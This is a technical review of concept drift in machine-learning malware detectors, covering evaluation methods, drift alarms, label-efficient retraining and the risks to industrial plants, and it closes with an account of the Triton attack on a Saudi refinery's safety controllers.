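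Attackers also deliberately change their programs to evade detectors. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) measures how much such changes could reduce detection, using Android apps from 2008 to 2020. The researchers made small alterations to the recorded properties of apps, such as the permissions they request. When models were tested on apps from years outside their training data, these alterations reversed about 22% of correct verdicts on one set of apps and 18% on another. For models that used records of what the apps did while running, the figure was 0.3% or less. Accuracy on altered data fell further as the gap between training and testing grew, and retraining on all the earlier years reduced this loss but did not eliminate it.

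The researchers altered the data rather than the apps, so some of the altered records may not match any working app. The percentages are more useful for spotting fragile detectors than for predicting how much malware a plant would miss.

### Three rules for a fair test over time

In 2019, Pendlebury and colleagues proposed three rules for tests that imitate the passing of time. One requires everything in the training data to be older than everything in the test data. Otherwise the model learns from malware that nobody could have collected yet. Another requires the malicious and harmless items in each test period to come from the same period. If the malware dates from 2018 and the harmless software from 2024, a model can score well by telling old programs from new ones.

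The remaining rule is that the share of malware in the test must be close to the share in real use, which the team estimated at about 10% for Android apps. One of their models, trained on data that were 90% malware, had an F1 of 0.96 when 90% of the test apps were malicious and 0.30 when 10% were. A plant would need to test with a share far below 10%.

A test that follows the rules produces a series of scores, usually one a month. To compare detectors, the team reduced the series to a single number, the Area Under Time (AUT):

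AUT(*f*, *N*) = 1 ÷ (*N* − 1) × the sum, for *k* from 1 to *N* − 1, of [*f*(*k*) + *f*(*k* + 1)] ÷ 2

*f*(*k*) is the score in month *k*, such as F1, and *N* is the number of months. The result lies between 0 and 1. If a detector's monthly F1 is 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65, the averages of neighbouring months are 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70. Their sum, 2.40, divided by 3 gives an AUT of 0.80. A detector that scored 0.80 every month would have the same AUT, but most managers would prefer it to one that has dropped to 0.65 and is still falling. Kan and colleagues therefore also calculate the AUT over shorter windows.

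Pendlebury and colleagues' 2019 results are now mainly of historical interest. Using 129,728 Android apps, they trained detectors on those from 2014 and tested them on those from the following 24 months. They compared this with ten-fold cross-validation, which shuffles the data, divides them into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine. Two well-known detectors had F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.83 in cross-validation, but their AUTs over the 24 months were 0.58 and 0.32. A deep network had the highest AUT, 0.64, which suggested that deep learning might age more slowly.

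The deep network's advantage disappeared when Kan and colleagues extended the test to 48 months and about twice as many apps. Its AUT was 0.49 and that of a simple linear model was 0.50, although both had scored about 0.85 in cross-validation. The linear model's AUT was 0.72 in the first year, 0.51 in the second and 0.39 in each of the last two. Sabbah and colleagues compared nine algorithms and likewise found no strong link between the type of algorithm and the amount of drift, though they used default settings. Drift also affected large language models that had seen a few labelled examples.

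Windows matters more than Android to a plant, and detectors aged less in tests on Windows programs. Kan and colleagues trained a detector on three months of Windows programs from 2017, and its AUT over the next 21 months was 0.80. They think Windows malware changes more slowly because Windows itself does. The score fell mostly at the start of 2018, when the people who compiled the dataset had deliberately added malware that was harder to detect, so ageing may not explain the whole fall. Detection of malicious PDF files showed almost no ageing, but that test lasted only ten weeks.

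### Two datasets that follow the rules and disagree

Evaluations that follow all three rules can still give very different results, as Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues found in *Breaking Out from the Tesseract* (2025). The revised paper, *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2026), compares five detectors on two Android datasets, APIGraph and Transcendent. Both datasets follow the rules, and the comparison uses the same years from each, 2014 to 2018. The researchers trained each detector on one year and tested it on the next, for every pair of consecutive years. A deep network had an average AUT of 0.90 on APIGraph and 0.70 on Transcendent. The other four detectors also scored lower on Transcendent, by 0.16 to 0.19.

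The APIGraph dataset counts an app as malware only if at least 15 antivirus engines flag it, whereas the Transcendent dataset requires only four, so APIGraph's malware is probably easier to recognise. Nearly all of APIGraph's harmless apps came from Google Play, and about 82% of its malware came from the VirusShare archive. To measure how much an app's source affects detection, Chow and colleagues built new sets with harmless apps from Google Play and malware from other app markets. The five detectors scored F1s of 0.81 to 0.94 on these sets, but only 0.06 to 0.08 when the researchers swapped the sources in the test set. The detectors had mostly learned which market an app came from, the shortcut that Arp and colleagues had described.

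Test results also depend on the training year. On Transcendent, the deep network's one-year AUT was 0.69, 0.74, 0.55 or 0.82, depending on the year the test began. A vendor that happened to test only the last pair of years could honestly have advertised 0.82. Chow and colleagues call this "temporal luck" and recommend reporting the average over several start dates and how much the results vary. A buyer could ask a vendor for both figures.

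Dates are less reliable than the rules for testing detectors require. Attackers can change the creation date stored in an Android app, and old malware keeps reappearing years after it was written. Chow and colleagues sampled apps with the same creation dates from a 2025 archive and from a reconstruction of that archive as it stood in 2019, and found different mixes of malware families. They then built a set of 196,450 Google Play apps from 2021 to 2023, following their own recommendations. The five detectors' average AUTs on this set ranged from 0.27 to 0.46. These results are for phone apps, so a plant can't assume that its own detector will age at the same rate, but they show how much a published figure depends on how the data was assembled.

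### Botnet traffic from 2018 and 2019

In *Benchmarking Machine Learning Models for IoT Malware Detection*, Lyon, Saeedizade and Sengupta ran a test closer to a plant's gateways. They sampled 25 million connections from IoT-23, the set of recorded IoT traffic that Liu and colleagues also used. In five-fold cross-validation, a random forest and LightGBM, another tree-based method, distinguished malicious from benign connections with an F1 of 0.998. A small neural network reached 0.996 and logistic regression 0.980.

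The researchers also varied the share of the data used for training from 30% to 80%. The random forest's F1 rose only from 0.9987 to 0.9992, and LightGBM's did not change. This is weak evidence that the detectors would work for plants with few labelled examples, because even 30% of the 25 million connections is 7.5 million. The test also covered conditions that the training data already represented.

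Identifying the type of malicious traffic was harder. The random forest's F1 was 0.84 with 40% of the data, 0.98 with 50%, 0.84 with 60% and 0.98 with 70%. Accuracy stayed above 99.8% throughout, so the jumps probably come from a very rare type of traffic that the model either learns or misses completely.

When Lyon and colleagues trained models on earlier months and tested them on later ones, the models did well at first and then got worse as new kinds of malicious traffic appeared. The random forest held up best. The researchers chart the decline but do not state its size.

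It is hard to tell how much of the decline is drift. IoT-23 has 23 recordings, made in only nine different months between May 2018 and September 2019. The malicious traffic in the first three of those months has only a general label. December 2018 has four named types, including floods and port scans, and January 2019 adds file downloads. With so few recordings, a new month often means a new recording session with different malware, and perhaps different devices. The models' inputs also included port numbers, the hour and the day of the week, which could help a model recognise one session and mislead it about the next. Drift over a year at one site and a change of laboratory set-up would look much the same in these results. The recordings are also at least seven years old, so they can't show how a detector trained today would age.

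*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) points out that better evidence would need many reliably dated malicious and harmless samples from a long period. Most existing long series cover Android apps, and Chow and colleagues say that no other field has large, dated collections of both malware and harmless programs. A recent Android series, *LAMDA* (2025), has apps from 2013 and 2014 for training and apps up to 2025 for testing.

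For Linux, the nearest equivalent is the test by Sanna and colleagues, whose models still did well on files newer than their training data. But they did so mostly by telling botnet programs from Debian ones, and that difference could last for years without helping to protect a plant. Carrillo-Mondéjar and colleagues studied how Linux malware changed from 2021 to 2023, but not how detectors aged. Industrial malware is too rare for a monthly series of tests.

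A plant's detector may well age more slowly than Android detectors do, because the harmless software on a pumping station's screen can stay the same for years and Mirai and Gafgyt still dominate Linux malware. But a plant is likely to go longer between updates than a phone.

### Noticing drift without labels

To detect ageing, engineers use alarms that need only the inputs or the model's own scores, because the error rate is hard to monitor. Monitoring it requires the true label of each item soon after the verdict, and *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* notes that malware labels usually arrive late. Malware that the detector misses and nobody discovers is never counted as an error.

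A distribution test compares recent data with the training data. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, finds the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. If 90% of the gateway's messages were shorter than 200 bytes during training and only 40% are now, the gap at 200 bytes is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Mavromatis, De Feo and Khan (2024), in *FLAME*, apply this test to the confidence of models running on microcontrollers, the small chips inside many sensors. Their alarm threshold is the average of recent test values plus three standard deviations. If recent values average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.02, a value above 0.16 triggers retraining. They tried it on 2.6 million Android apps over 80 months. Without updates, the F1 score dropped by about 20% after the first few months. With the alarm, the models did about as well as models retrained every month and sent almost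 two-thirds less data over the network.

Other alarms measure how far an item is from known examples. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) describes one such system, CADE, which trains a network to place items of the same class close together and items of different classes far apart. CADE treats an item that lands far from every group as drifting and indicates which features make the item unusual.

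In *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware*, Mishra and Stamp (2025) divided Android malware into batches by date, grouped similar samples within each batch and used the silhouette coefficient to track how clearly the groups separated. If a sample's average distance is 2 to the others in its own group and 8 to those in the nearest other group, its coefficient is (8 − 2) ÷ 8, or 0.75. Values near zero mean that the groups overlap. Mishra and Stamp compared models that they never retrained, retrained at regular intervals or retrained when the coefficient signalled drift, and concluded that this way of detecting drift worked.

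All these alarms detect change, which may or may not harm accuracy. APNIC's *Reliable IoT network traffic inference* (2025), a blog post from the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, shows this with traffic from four IoT devices. Researchers trained a model to tell the devices apart using a year of data, then followed it until the end of 2023. For one device, the largest packet size drifted into the range the model associated with another device. Accuracy dropped in November 2022 and recovered in October 2023, when the sizes moved back. For a second device, the packet sizes drifted far but stayed in the range the model assigned to it, so accuracy did not fall.

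The correct verdict can also change while the inputs stay the same. For example, when a maintenance company's contract ends, its connections look exactly as they did before, so no test of the inputs can detect the change.

Azizi and colleagues measured how often such an alarm is wrong. For each device type, their detector learns the usual values of each of the 22 measurements and treats the least likely 1% as unusual. It flags a connection if any measurement is unusual. It flagged 77% of the connections that the ageing model misidentified. But in the first six months it also flagged about 29% of those that the model identified correctly, and that share grew later.

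Some of these false flags are expected even without drift. If the 22 measurements were independent, there would be about a 20% chance (1 − 0.99²²) that at least one fell in its unusual 1%. The rest came from new but harmless behaviour, so the researchers recommend updating the drift detector as well. At a plant, an alarm like this is a reason to check some recent verdicts by hand, but it is too weak a signal to start retraining automatically.

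### Holding back a verdict

A detector can also withhold its verdict on items unlike anything in its training data. Transcend and its successor Transcendent do this for malware, using a method called conformal evaluation. Suppose the vendor holds 1,000 harmless files out of training and gives each a strangeness value, such as one minus the model's score for "harmless". The model then labels a new file harmless, but only 4 of the 1,000 files (0.4%) are at least as strange. With a cut-off of 5%, the system rejects the verdict and quarantines the file.

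Such a cut-off also rejects about 5% of ordinary harmless items when nothing has drifted. That is manageable for a server that receives 40 new files a week, but a site with 50,000 connections a day would have 2,500 unresolved cases daily. The strangeness value can also miss the model's errors, because a value calculated from the model's own scores will be low when the model is wrongly certain about an unfamiliar file.

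Kan and colleagues tested rejection on their Android data, along with two other ways to slow ageing. One adjusted the share of malware in the original training set, which needs no new labels. The other labelled every app and retrained the models monthly. The table shows the results for the 48 months, in which the models had to classify 201,490 apps.

| Method | Apps labelled for retraining | Apps quarantined (linear / deep) | AUT, linear model | AUT, deep network |
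|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Adjusted training mix | 0 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Rejection | 0 | 29,391 / 35,127 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Rejection and adjusted mix | 0 | 10,891 / 19,695 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Monthly retraining on everything | 201,490 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Rejection helped the deep network more than the linear model, but neither improved nearly as much as it did with monthly retraining. The gain may also be overstated, because a quarantined app presumably counts as neither caught nor missed until somebody examines it. In the 2019 experiments, rejection lowered one detector's AUT from 0.32 to 0.28. The deep network quarantined 35,127 apps, or about 24 a day. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 items a day by hand, but a small water works has nobody to do this.

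A plant's options for handling a rejected item depend on where the item is. A file on a contractor's USB stick can be kept off the engineering workstation while an engineer compares its fingerprint with the one the software maker publishes, runs it in a sandbox or sends it to the detector's vendor. Stopping a program already running on the operator screen could leave the operators unable to monitor the tank, so it is safer to leave it running, record what it does and prepare a spare machine before anyone removes it. There is no time for an analyst to examine an unfamiliar command on its way to the PLC, but the detector can raise an alarm, and an operator can check whether a colleague sent the command.

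A sudden rise in rejected items is a useful sign of drift. If a water works normally gets three a week but gets forty the morning after a software update, the update is the likely cause. An engineer should still check each of the forty against the vendor's list of changed files, since an intruder's program might be among them.

### Getting a new model into the plant

Retraining only helps once the new model is running, and plants install updates slowly. If a vendor's training data end in January, testing lasts until March, and a water works has maintenance windows in June and December, the data are roughly five months old when the model is installed and eleven months old by the next window. In the first year of Kan and colleagues' Android test, the linear model's AUT was 0.75, 0.74 and 0.74 in the first three quarters and 0.62 in the fourth. On that pattern, the decline would start shortly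 before the December window, and missing one window would leave the detector running well into its second year, when performance was much worse.

The delay depends on where the detector runs. Replacing a model on the site server or the computer attached to a passive tap does not interrupt the pumps, so the plant could do it outside a maintenance window. Changing a detector inside the PLC means loading a new control program and checking that the pump still behaves correctly, so plants avoid doing it more often than necessary.

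The model file also needs protection on its way to the plant, because anyone who can replace it can make the detector ignore a particular program. Signed updates protect against this. The vendor calculates a fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key, and the gateway checks the signature with the matching public key before installing the file. The check fails if someone has altered the file. A valid signature shows where the file came from, but not whether the new model detects malware well.

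Before relying on a new model, a plant can run it in shadow mode, on live data but with nobody acting on its output, and compare its alarms with the old model's. A few weeks of this would show whether the new model wrongly flags, for instance, the programming software on the engineering workstation. It would show little about how much malware the model misses, because a plant normally has almost no malware to detect.

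The plant also needs rollback, a way to restore the old version. It has to restore the old model, its alarm threshold and the software that prepares its inputs together, because a threshold chosen for one model doesn't apply to another. But an old version still carries a valid signature, so an intruder could use rollback to install a model from years ago. Limiting rollback to the previous version reduces that risk.

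Retraining a network only on this year's malware may also make it stop recognising older families, because training changes the same internal values that store what it learned before. This matters in plants, where old malware may still reach old machines it can infect. Companies told Chow and colleagues that they still see malware circulating years after it first appeared.

Mavromatis and colleagues reduce forgetting by mixing old samples into each new training set. The newest period supplies half, and the older ones supply progressively less. With five periods of equal size, the shares are 50%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%. They report overall F1 for each month, which does not show how well the updated models still detected the oldest families.

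Random selection of this kind works better for common malware than for rare malware. The method keeps only 5% of the samples from the oldest of the five periods, so if that period contained ten samples of a tool for attacking heating controllers, the chance of losing all ten would be about 60% (0.95¹⁰). A vendor serving industrial customers would do better to keep every industrial sample permanently and test each new model on all of them before release.

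## Keeping a detector current with few labels

Retraining a detector requires new examples correctly labeled as malicious or benign, and plants have very few. Researchers have tested several ways to retrain with fewer labeled examples, mostly on Android apps or Windows files and in a few cases on IoT traffic, so none of the experiments directly shows how much work a plant would save.

### Why plants have so few labels

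Malware written for industrial equipment is rare. Wylie had counted nine working programs by June 2025. A plant that catches an attack also has reasons not to disclose it, because a recording would show outsiders the network's layout and the defence that failed. Some attacks are never recorded as industrial because companies often log them as IT incidents.

Harmless examples of industrial software are scarce too. Anyone can download thousands of Debian programs, as Sanna and colleagues did, but the software that programs a PLC or runs a vendor's gateway is usually proprietary, and researchers may not have access to it or permission to publish it. Public collections therefore contain few of the files that a plant's detector must learn not to flag.

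Confirming a label also takes skill. *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (2015) points out that anyone who can read can label text, but labeling malware takes an expert because malware is technical and deceptive. At the water works, the expert would also have to know the plant, because the quickest way to tell an attack on the pump controller from an engineer's update may be to check the maintenance log.

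### What a few thousand labels cost

In the retraining experiment in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, the LSTM performed best with 2,961 labelled records from the new network, while the decision tree improved only with 14,805. If each label takes five minutes, the smaller set would take about 247 hours to label, or six weeks of full-time work, and the larger one about 1,234 hours, or 31 weeks.

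A small utility may have a few operators and no security staff. If one operator can spare half a day a week, labeling the smaller set takes more than a year and the larger one nearly six years. Azizi and colleagues' device classifier began to lose accuracy after about six months without updates, so the early labels could be out of date before the operator finished.

Five minutes per label is only a rough figure. An analyst can label thousands of near-identical connections from a port scan after one look, but may need a day for an unfamiliar program. The usual estimate is 80 labels a day. *SEED* (Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the output of one analyst, which works out at six minutes per label. *DRMD* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the capacity of a whole company, in which case each label takes longer.

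The minimum number of labels needed is unclear. When Lyon and colleagues varied the amount of training data from IoT-23, their smallest training set still had 7.5 million connections.

### Labels from antivirus verdicts

To label hundreds of thousands of files, researchers usually look each one up on VirusTotal, a website that scans files with dozens of antivirus products, and count how many products flag it. In *Is It Overkill?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues applied a common version of this method to Android apps from 2015 to 2021. They labelled an app benign if no product flagged it and malicious if at least four did, and dropped the rest. This left about 279,000 benign apps and 32,000 malicious ones.

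Researchers choose the cut-off, and *Don't Pick the Cherry* (2019) showed that changing the labelling scheme changes both the training set and the measured accuracy. Dropping the apps with one to three flags also removes many of the doubtful cases from the test, although a detector in use still has to classify them.

Verdicts also arrive late. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (2020) reports that antivirus products took about 19 days to detect most of the threats in two malware collections. Suppose no product flags a new Mirai variant on the first day, so the counting rule labels it benign. Three weeks later ten products flag it, and the rule labels it malicious. A model retrained in between has learned from the wrong label, and it may keep classifying the variant as benign until somebody corrects the label.

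Amalapuram and colleagues' system keeps a store of old examples for later retraining. It adds new examples only after a fixed delay, when the verdicts on them have had time to settle, so the store is always somewhat out of date.

Late verdicts can also make a detector look more accurate in testing than it would be in use. In the 2015 experiments in *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*, a detector appeared to catch 91% of malware at a 0.5% false-alarm rate when its training labels included verdicts that did not yet exist when the test files appeared. With only the labels available at the time, it caught 72%.

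Vote counting would probably work worst on the malware that plant operators worry about most. It would have labelled FrostyGoop benign, since antivirus vendors missed it at first. Network traffic has no equivalent of VirusTotal, so somebody has to work out what each connection was for.

### Choosing what the expert labels

Active learning means choosing the few items for a human to label that will most improve the model when it is retrained. Each month, the current model scores the new files and software ranks them. An expert labels the files at the top of the list, up to a fixed limit, and engineers retrain the model with the newly labeled files added.

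The simplest ranking puts the files with the least certain scores first, using the margin |2*s* − 1| for a score *s* between 0 and 1. A file that scores 0.55 has a margin of 0.10 and one that scores 0.98 has a margin of 0.96, so the expert gets the 0.55 file first. BADGE, a more elaborate method, selects files that are uncertain and also different from one another.

In *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026) compared such methods on 1.5 million Windows files from 2017 and 2018. They trained a random forest on the first month and updated it monthly. The table gives its average recall at a threshold that flags 1% of harmless files. Recall was 56.6% without retraining and 86.7% with every new file labelled.

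| Share of new files labelled | Random choice | Smallest margin | BADGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 67.0% | 58.9% | 69.0% |
| 2% | 72.4% | 63.6% | 73.5% |
| 5% | 75.1% | 77.1% | 79.6% |
| 10% | 79.0% | 84.2% | 84.8% |

With a tenth of the labels, BADGE came within two points of full labelling. With 1% or 2% of the labels, choosing the samples with the smallest margins was worse than choosing at random, probably because those samples resemble one another and represent the new data poorly. On Android apps, the gains were smaller because less performance had been lost. A random forest's recall on these apps was 71.9% without updates, 80.6% with BADGE and 10% of the labels, and 83.1% with full labelling.

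The Windows collection averages about 62,500 files a month, so even a 90% reduction in labeling leaves 6,250 labels, or roughly 520 hours of work, each month. That is a workload for a security company with several analysts. The dataset's own labels also stood in for the expert's, so the results don't account for late or incorrect labels.

Smaller labeling budgets can work too. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) gave two Android detectors 50 labels a month, about four hours' work. When the labeled apps were chosen at random, the detectors missed 47.7% of the malware in one dataset and 24.2% in the other. Labeling the apps the detectors were least certain about cut the misses to 29.0% and 15.8%, and also reduced false alarms.

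Azizi and colleagues found the opposite on IoT traffic, though their task was to recognise types of device, not malware. They had 3.38 million connections from a two-year recording, about 33,000 a week, and tried labelling 0.1% of them, roughly 32 a week. With that many labels, choosing connections at random gave an average F1 of 0.897, against 0.885 for choosing those with the least certain scores. Labelling every connection that their drift alarm flagged gave 0.917, but took 27 times as many labels. The flagged connections all came from a few of the new patterns, and the classifier never learned the others.

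They recommend using the drift alarm to decide how many connections to label, then picking those connections at random. This cut labelling by a further 17% and barely lowered F1 (0.893).

Labelling a random sample of connections works well when every class is common, but malware is rare in a plant. Suppose a site has 350,000 connections a week, 35 of them from an infection. A random sample of 32 would have about a 0.3% chance of including any of those 35. Training on random samples can teach a detector how the plant's harmless traffic has changed, which should reduce false alarms, but the samples will hardly ever include an attack.

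### Letting the model label its own files

A pseudo-label is a label that the model assigns to a new item, usually because the item's score is close to 0 or 1. Engineers then retrain the model as if the label were correct. This takes little effort, but it can compound the model's mistakes, a problem researchers call self-poisoning. For example, if a new piece of malware scores 0.02, it enters the training data as benign, and the retrained model may score the next copy at 0.01.

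ADAPT uses different thresholds for the two labels to limit the damage. With thresholds tuned on one of the Android datasets, it labelled an app malicious if the model's estimated probability of malware was above roughly 0.63 to 0.70, but benign only if the estimated probability that the app was harmless was above 0.96 to 0.98. Alam and colleagues reason that malware writers try hard to make their apps look harmless, whereas makers of harmless apps have no motive to imitate malware.

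The thresholds also move each month:

new threshold = λ × average score + (1 − λ) × base threshold

The average covers that month's files with the same verdict, and λ is a setting between 0 and 1. If the base threshold for malware is 0.70, the average score is 0.60 and λ is 0.5, the new threshold is 0.65. So when malware drifts and its scores fall, the method can still catch some of it. ADAPT then adds altered copies of the files and blends of pairs of files, and retrains the model. The blends make it less prone to extreme scores.

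The table shows ADAPT's results with XGBoost, the tree-based method that improved most consistently. The figures are averages over the test months, or weeks for the PDF files.

| Files tested | Missed, no updates | Missed, ADAPT | Missed, true labels | False alarms, no updates / ADAPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android, 2020–21 | 65.6% | 56.6% | 41.2% | 0.66% / 0.24% |
| Android, 2013–18 | 42.7% | 22.2% | 17.6% | 0.97% / 2.26% |
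| Windows, 2020 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.30% / 0.24% |
| Windows, 2018 | 11.4% | 8.7% | 10.1% | 3.58% / 4.45% |
| PDF, 2012 | 3.2% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.14% / 0.10% |

Misses fell on all five datasets, so self-labelling doesn't have to make a detector worse. In two cases false alarms rose, and some of the improvement there may come from flagging more files. ADAPT still relies on some labels, because Alam and colleagues chose its settings using correctly labelled files from after the training period, six months of them for Android. However, they reused the settings from the 2020 Windows files unchanged on the 2018 ones.

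Minnei and colleagues got the opposite result. When they updated their Windows detector with pseudo-labels alone, its recall was between 47% and 52%, compared with 56.6% without updates. Adding more pseudo-labels generally made the results worse. On Android apps, the same methods never beat the detector that got no updates.

The two papers may disagree less than it seems. Minnei and colleagues used a random forest on Windows files, and ADAPT did not improve a random forest on either Windows dataset. On the 2018 files, the random forest's miss rate stayed at 21.7%. Minnei and colleagues also used simpler rules for choosing pseudo-labels, and their test period extended into 2018, when the people who compiled the dataset added harder malware. Pseudo-labels from a model that is already often wrong are unreliable. On both Windows datasets, the four older self-labelling methods that Alam and colleagues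 tried all had a lower F1 than an XGBoost model that was never updated, and one of them flagged 92% of the harmless files from 2018.

Self-labelling without supervision does reinforce a detector's misses, but a few human labels help a good deal. Minnei and colleagues had experts label a small batch first, retrained the model, and only then let it label some of the rest. This beat expert labels alone when the labelling budget was below about 2%. With more expert labels, the model's own labels added little or did slight harm. Alam and colleagues found a similar gain with 50 expert labels a month. Adding ADAPT cut the miss rate on one Android dataset from 15.8% to 9.6%, but raised the false-alarm rate from 0.36% to 0.79%.

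Neither method helps with malware that the model scores as clearly harmless. Active learning skips it because the score isn't uncertain, and pseudo-labelling marks it as benign. Strict thresholds don't catch this mistake, and an attacker might cause it by submitting files designed to shift the model, a risk that Alam and colleagues leave unresolved. A plant that uses pseudo-labels should at least keep a dated copy of every file or connection labelled this way, so engineers can remove a bad batch after an incident and retrain the model.

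### Learning when to defer to an analyst

Most systems train a detector first and then add a rule for uncertain cases. DRMD, which McFadden and colleagues tested only on Android apps, instead trains a single network to call each app benign, call it malicious, or defer to an analyst. The network learns through reinforcement learning, trying these options and adjusting towards those that earn more points.

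About 10% of the apps are malware, so a verdict on malware is worth ten times as many points as one on a harmless app. Verdicts on recent apps are also worth more than verdicts on old ones. For a malicious app from the start of the training data, the network gains 5 points for a correct verdict and loses 5 for a wrong one. For a harmless app from the same period, it gains or loses 0.5. If the network defers on that malicious app, it gains 0.5 points if its verdict would have been wrong and loses 50 if it would have been right, ignoring a small fixed penalty. The network therefore learns to defer only when it is likely to be wrong.

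McFadden and colleagues compared DRMD with ordinary detectors that could defer the same number of apps to an analyst. DRMD had a higher AUT (F1 averaged over time) in 11 of 12 settings. On apps from 2021 to 2023 described by 10,000 properties, it deferred about 53 apps a month and reached an AUT of 0.67, against 0.64 for the best alternative. With 379 properties, its AUT was 0.54 and it deferred 630 apps a month, which would take an analyst more than 50 hours.

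Retraining on the deferred apps raised the score from 0.54 to 0.67 with the compact description, but required 947 labels a month. When the network deferred only about three apps a month, retraining on them lowered the score from 0.59 to 0.54. On one set of apps, the older methods did better when many labels were available. With 400 labels a month, DRMD scored 0.75 and the best ordinary detector 0.83. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

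For a plant, the number of deferrals matters as much as the score. A vendor's analysts may be able to handle fifty a month if the plant can wait for an answer.

### Training on benign behaviour alone

A plant can train a detector without finding attack examples by using only a few weeks of data from normal operation, as MinMax does with sensor readings. When the process changes, the engineers record normal operation again.

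Amalapuram and colleagues describe earlier work that found a detector only needs to keep up with changes in harmless software. They say such methods may fail when new malware resembles harmless software that has changed. At the water works, for example, an intruder might connect at the same hours and with the same tools as a new maintenance company.

The drift alarm that Azizi and colleagues built for their device classifier also learns only what is usual. Making it more sensitive catches more misidentified connections but also flags more correct ones. When it treated the least likely 0.1% of values as unusual, it flagged 65% of the misidentified connections and 42% of the correctly identified ones. At 10%, it flagged 95% of the misidentified connections and 74% of the correctly identified ones. These figures are averages over two years without updates.

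Labeling a recording "benign" takes little effort, but someone still has to vouch that it contains no malicious traffic. If a botnet program was already on the gateway during those weeks, the model will learn its traffic as normal. Engineers can reduce this risk by checking the recording against the list of permitted connections and the maintenance log, which takes hours instead of weeks.

### Sharing what several sites have learned

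Federated learning, in which sites train a shared model without pooling their traffic, depends on how a central server combines the sites' versions of the model. The server usually averages their weights in proportion to the amount of data at each site, sends the result back to every site and repeats the process. If a weight is 0.20 at a site with 3,000 records and 0.60 at a site with 1,000, its value in the shared model is (3,000 × 0.20 + 1,000 × 0.60) ÷ 4,000, or 0.30.

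This could let a utility that has never had a Mirai infection benefit from one that has. Bilal and colleagues' results from joint training on IoT traffic suggest that the gain can be large. But all three of their datasets contained plenty of labelled attacks, and utilities with no attacks on record would still have no examples to train on if they worked together.

Averaging can also dilute rare cases. Suppose ten utilities hold equal amounts of data and only one has recorded an attack on a chlorine controller. If training there moves a weight from 0.20 to 0.60 and the other nine leave it at 0.20, the weight in the shared model becomes 0.24, and the next round starts from that value. Labelling mistakes also spread through averaging, since one site's undetected infection enters the shared model as normal traffic. If the site that recorded the chlorine attack were willing to share the recording,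 the others could add it to their own training data.

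## What a missed infection can do in a plant, and where to set the alarm threshold

With so few labelled attacks to learn from, even a regularly retrained detector will miss some infections. Many missed infections do a plant little harm. A botnet program on a security camera may waste bandwidth for months without affecting the process, whereas an intruder on the engineering workstation could change the chlorine dose. A plant needs a rough idea of how much harm a missed infection and a false alarm would each do before it can decide how suspicious a file or connection must be to set off an alarm.

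### From a missed infection to physical harm

At the water works, a missed infection can poison someone only if the malware, or whoever controls it, reaches a machine that can command the chlorine dosing pump and raises the dose. The concentration then has to stay high until the water reaches people's taps. These steps take time, and several barriers may interrupt them.

Operators may notice the chlorine reading rising and switch the pump off by hand. An interlock, a rule or circuit that blocks a dangerous combination of actions, might stop the dosing pump from running faster than the water flow allows. If the plant has a safety instrumented system, it closes the dosing valve at a fixed limit. Some equipment also has relief valves, which a spring holds shut until the pressure gets too high. Malware cannot affect the spring, but a relief valve only keeps a pipe or tank from bursting and does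 not limit the chlorine level.

Suppose, using invented figures, that operators fail to react in time to one dangerous dose in 10, the interlock fails in one case in 10, and the safety system fails in one case in 100. If these failures are unrelated, all three happen together in 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/100, or one case in 10,000. A missed infection would then cost the plant little more than the clean-up.

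Engineers usually estimate such figures for accidental faults, such as a stuck valve, but an intruder can make several barriers fail together. Someone who controls the operator screen can make it show a normal chlorine reading, and someone who can reprogram the PLC can delete any interlock in its program. An intruder who does both leaves only the safety system, and the chance of harm rises from one in 10,000 to one in 100. If the intruder has also disabled the safety system, the chlorine line has no automatic protection.

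### Triton: safety controllers at a Saudi refinery

Triton (listed by Wylie as TRISIS) reached the last of these barriers. Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) reconstructs the attack on Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex on the Red Sea. On 2 June 2017, the intruders accidentally tripped one safety controller, halting operations for seven days. Engineers blamed a mechanical fault and restarted the plant. On 4 August, six safety controllers shut the plant down again for ten days, which cost an estimated $938,000 in lost revenue.

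Nobody was hurt, partly because the malware had faults. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), bugs in Triton caused an anomaly that the safety controllers detected, and the plant went into a safe state. Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019) reports that Julian Gutmanis, who worked on the response, said the worst case would have been a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide gas.

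ICS-CERT's *HatMan* (2017), a US government analysis that uses a third name for the malware, explains that disabling a safety system does not cause an accident by itself, because the safety system does not run the process and a healthy process continues as before. Physical harm requires an attack on the process at the same time. A plant with a disabled safety system can look normal for months while having much less protection than its engineers believe.

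A file scanner would have had only a small chance of catching Triton. ICS-CERT did not publish a rule for recognising the malware's files until four months after the August shutdown. The rule cannot run on the safety controller, and the files may not be present on any workstation. A machine-learning detector on the engineering workstation might have flagged the new program, but no test on Triton supports that.

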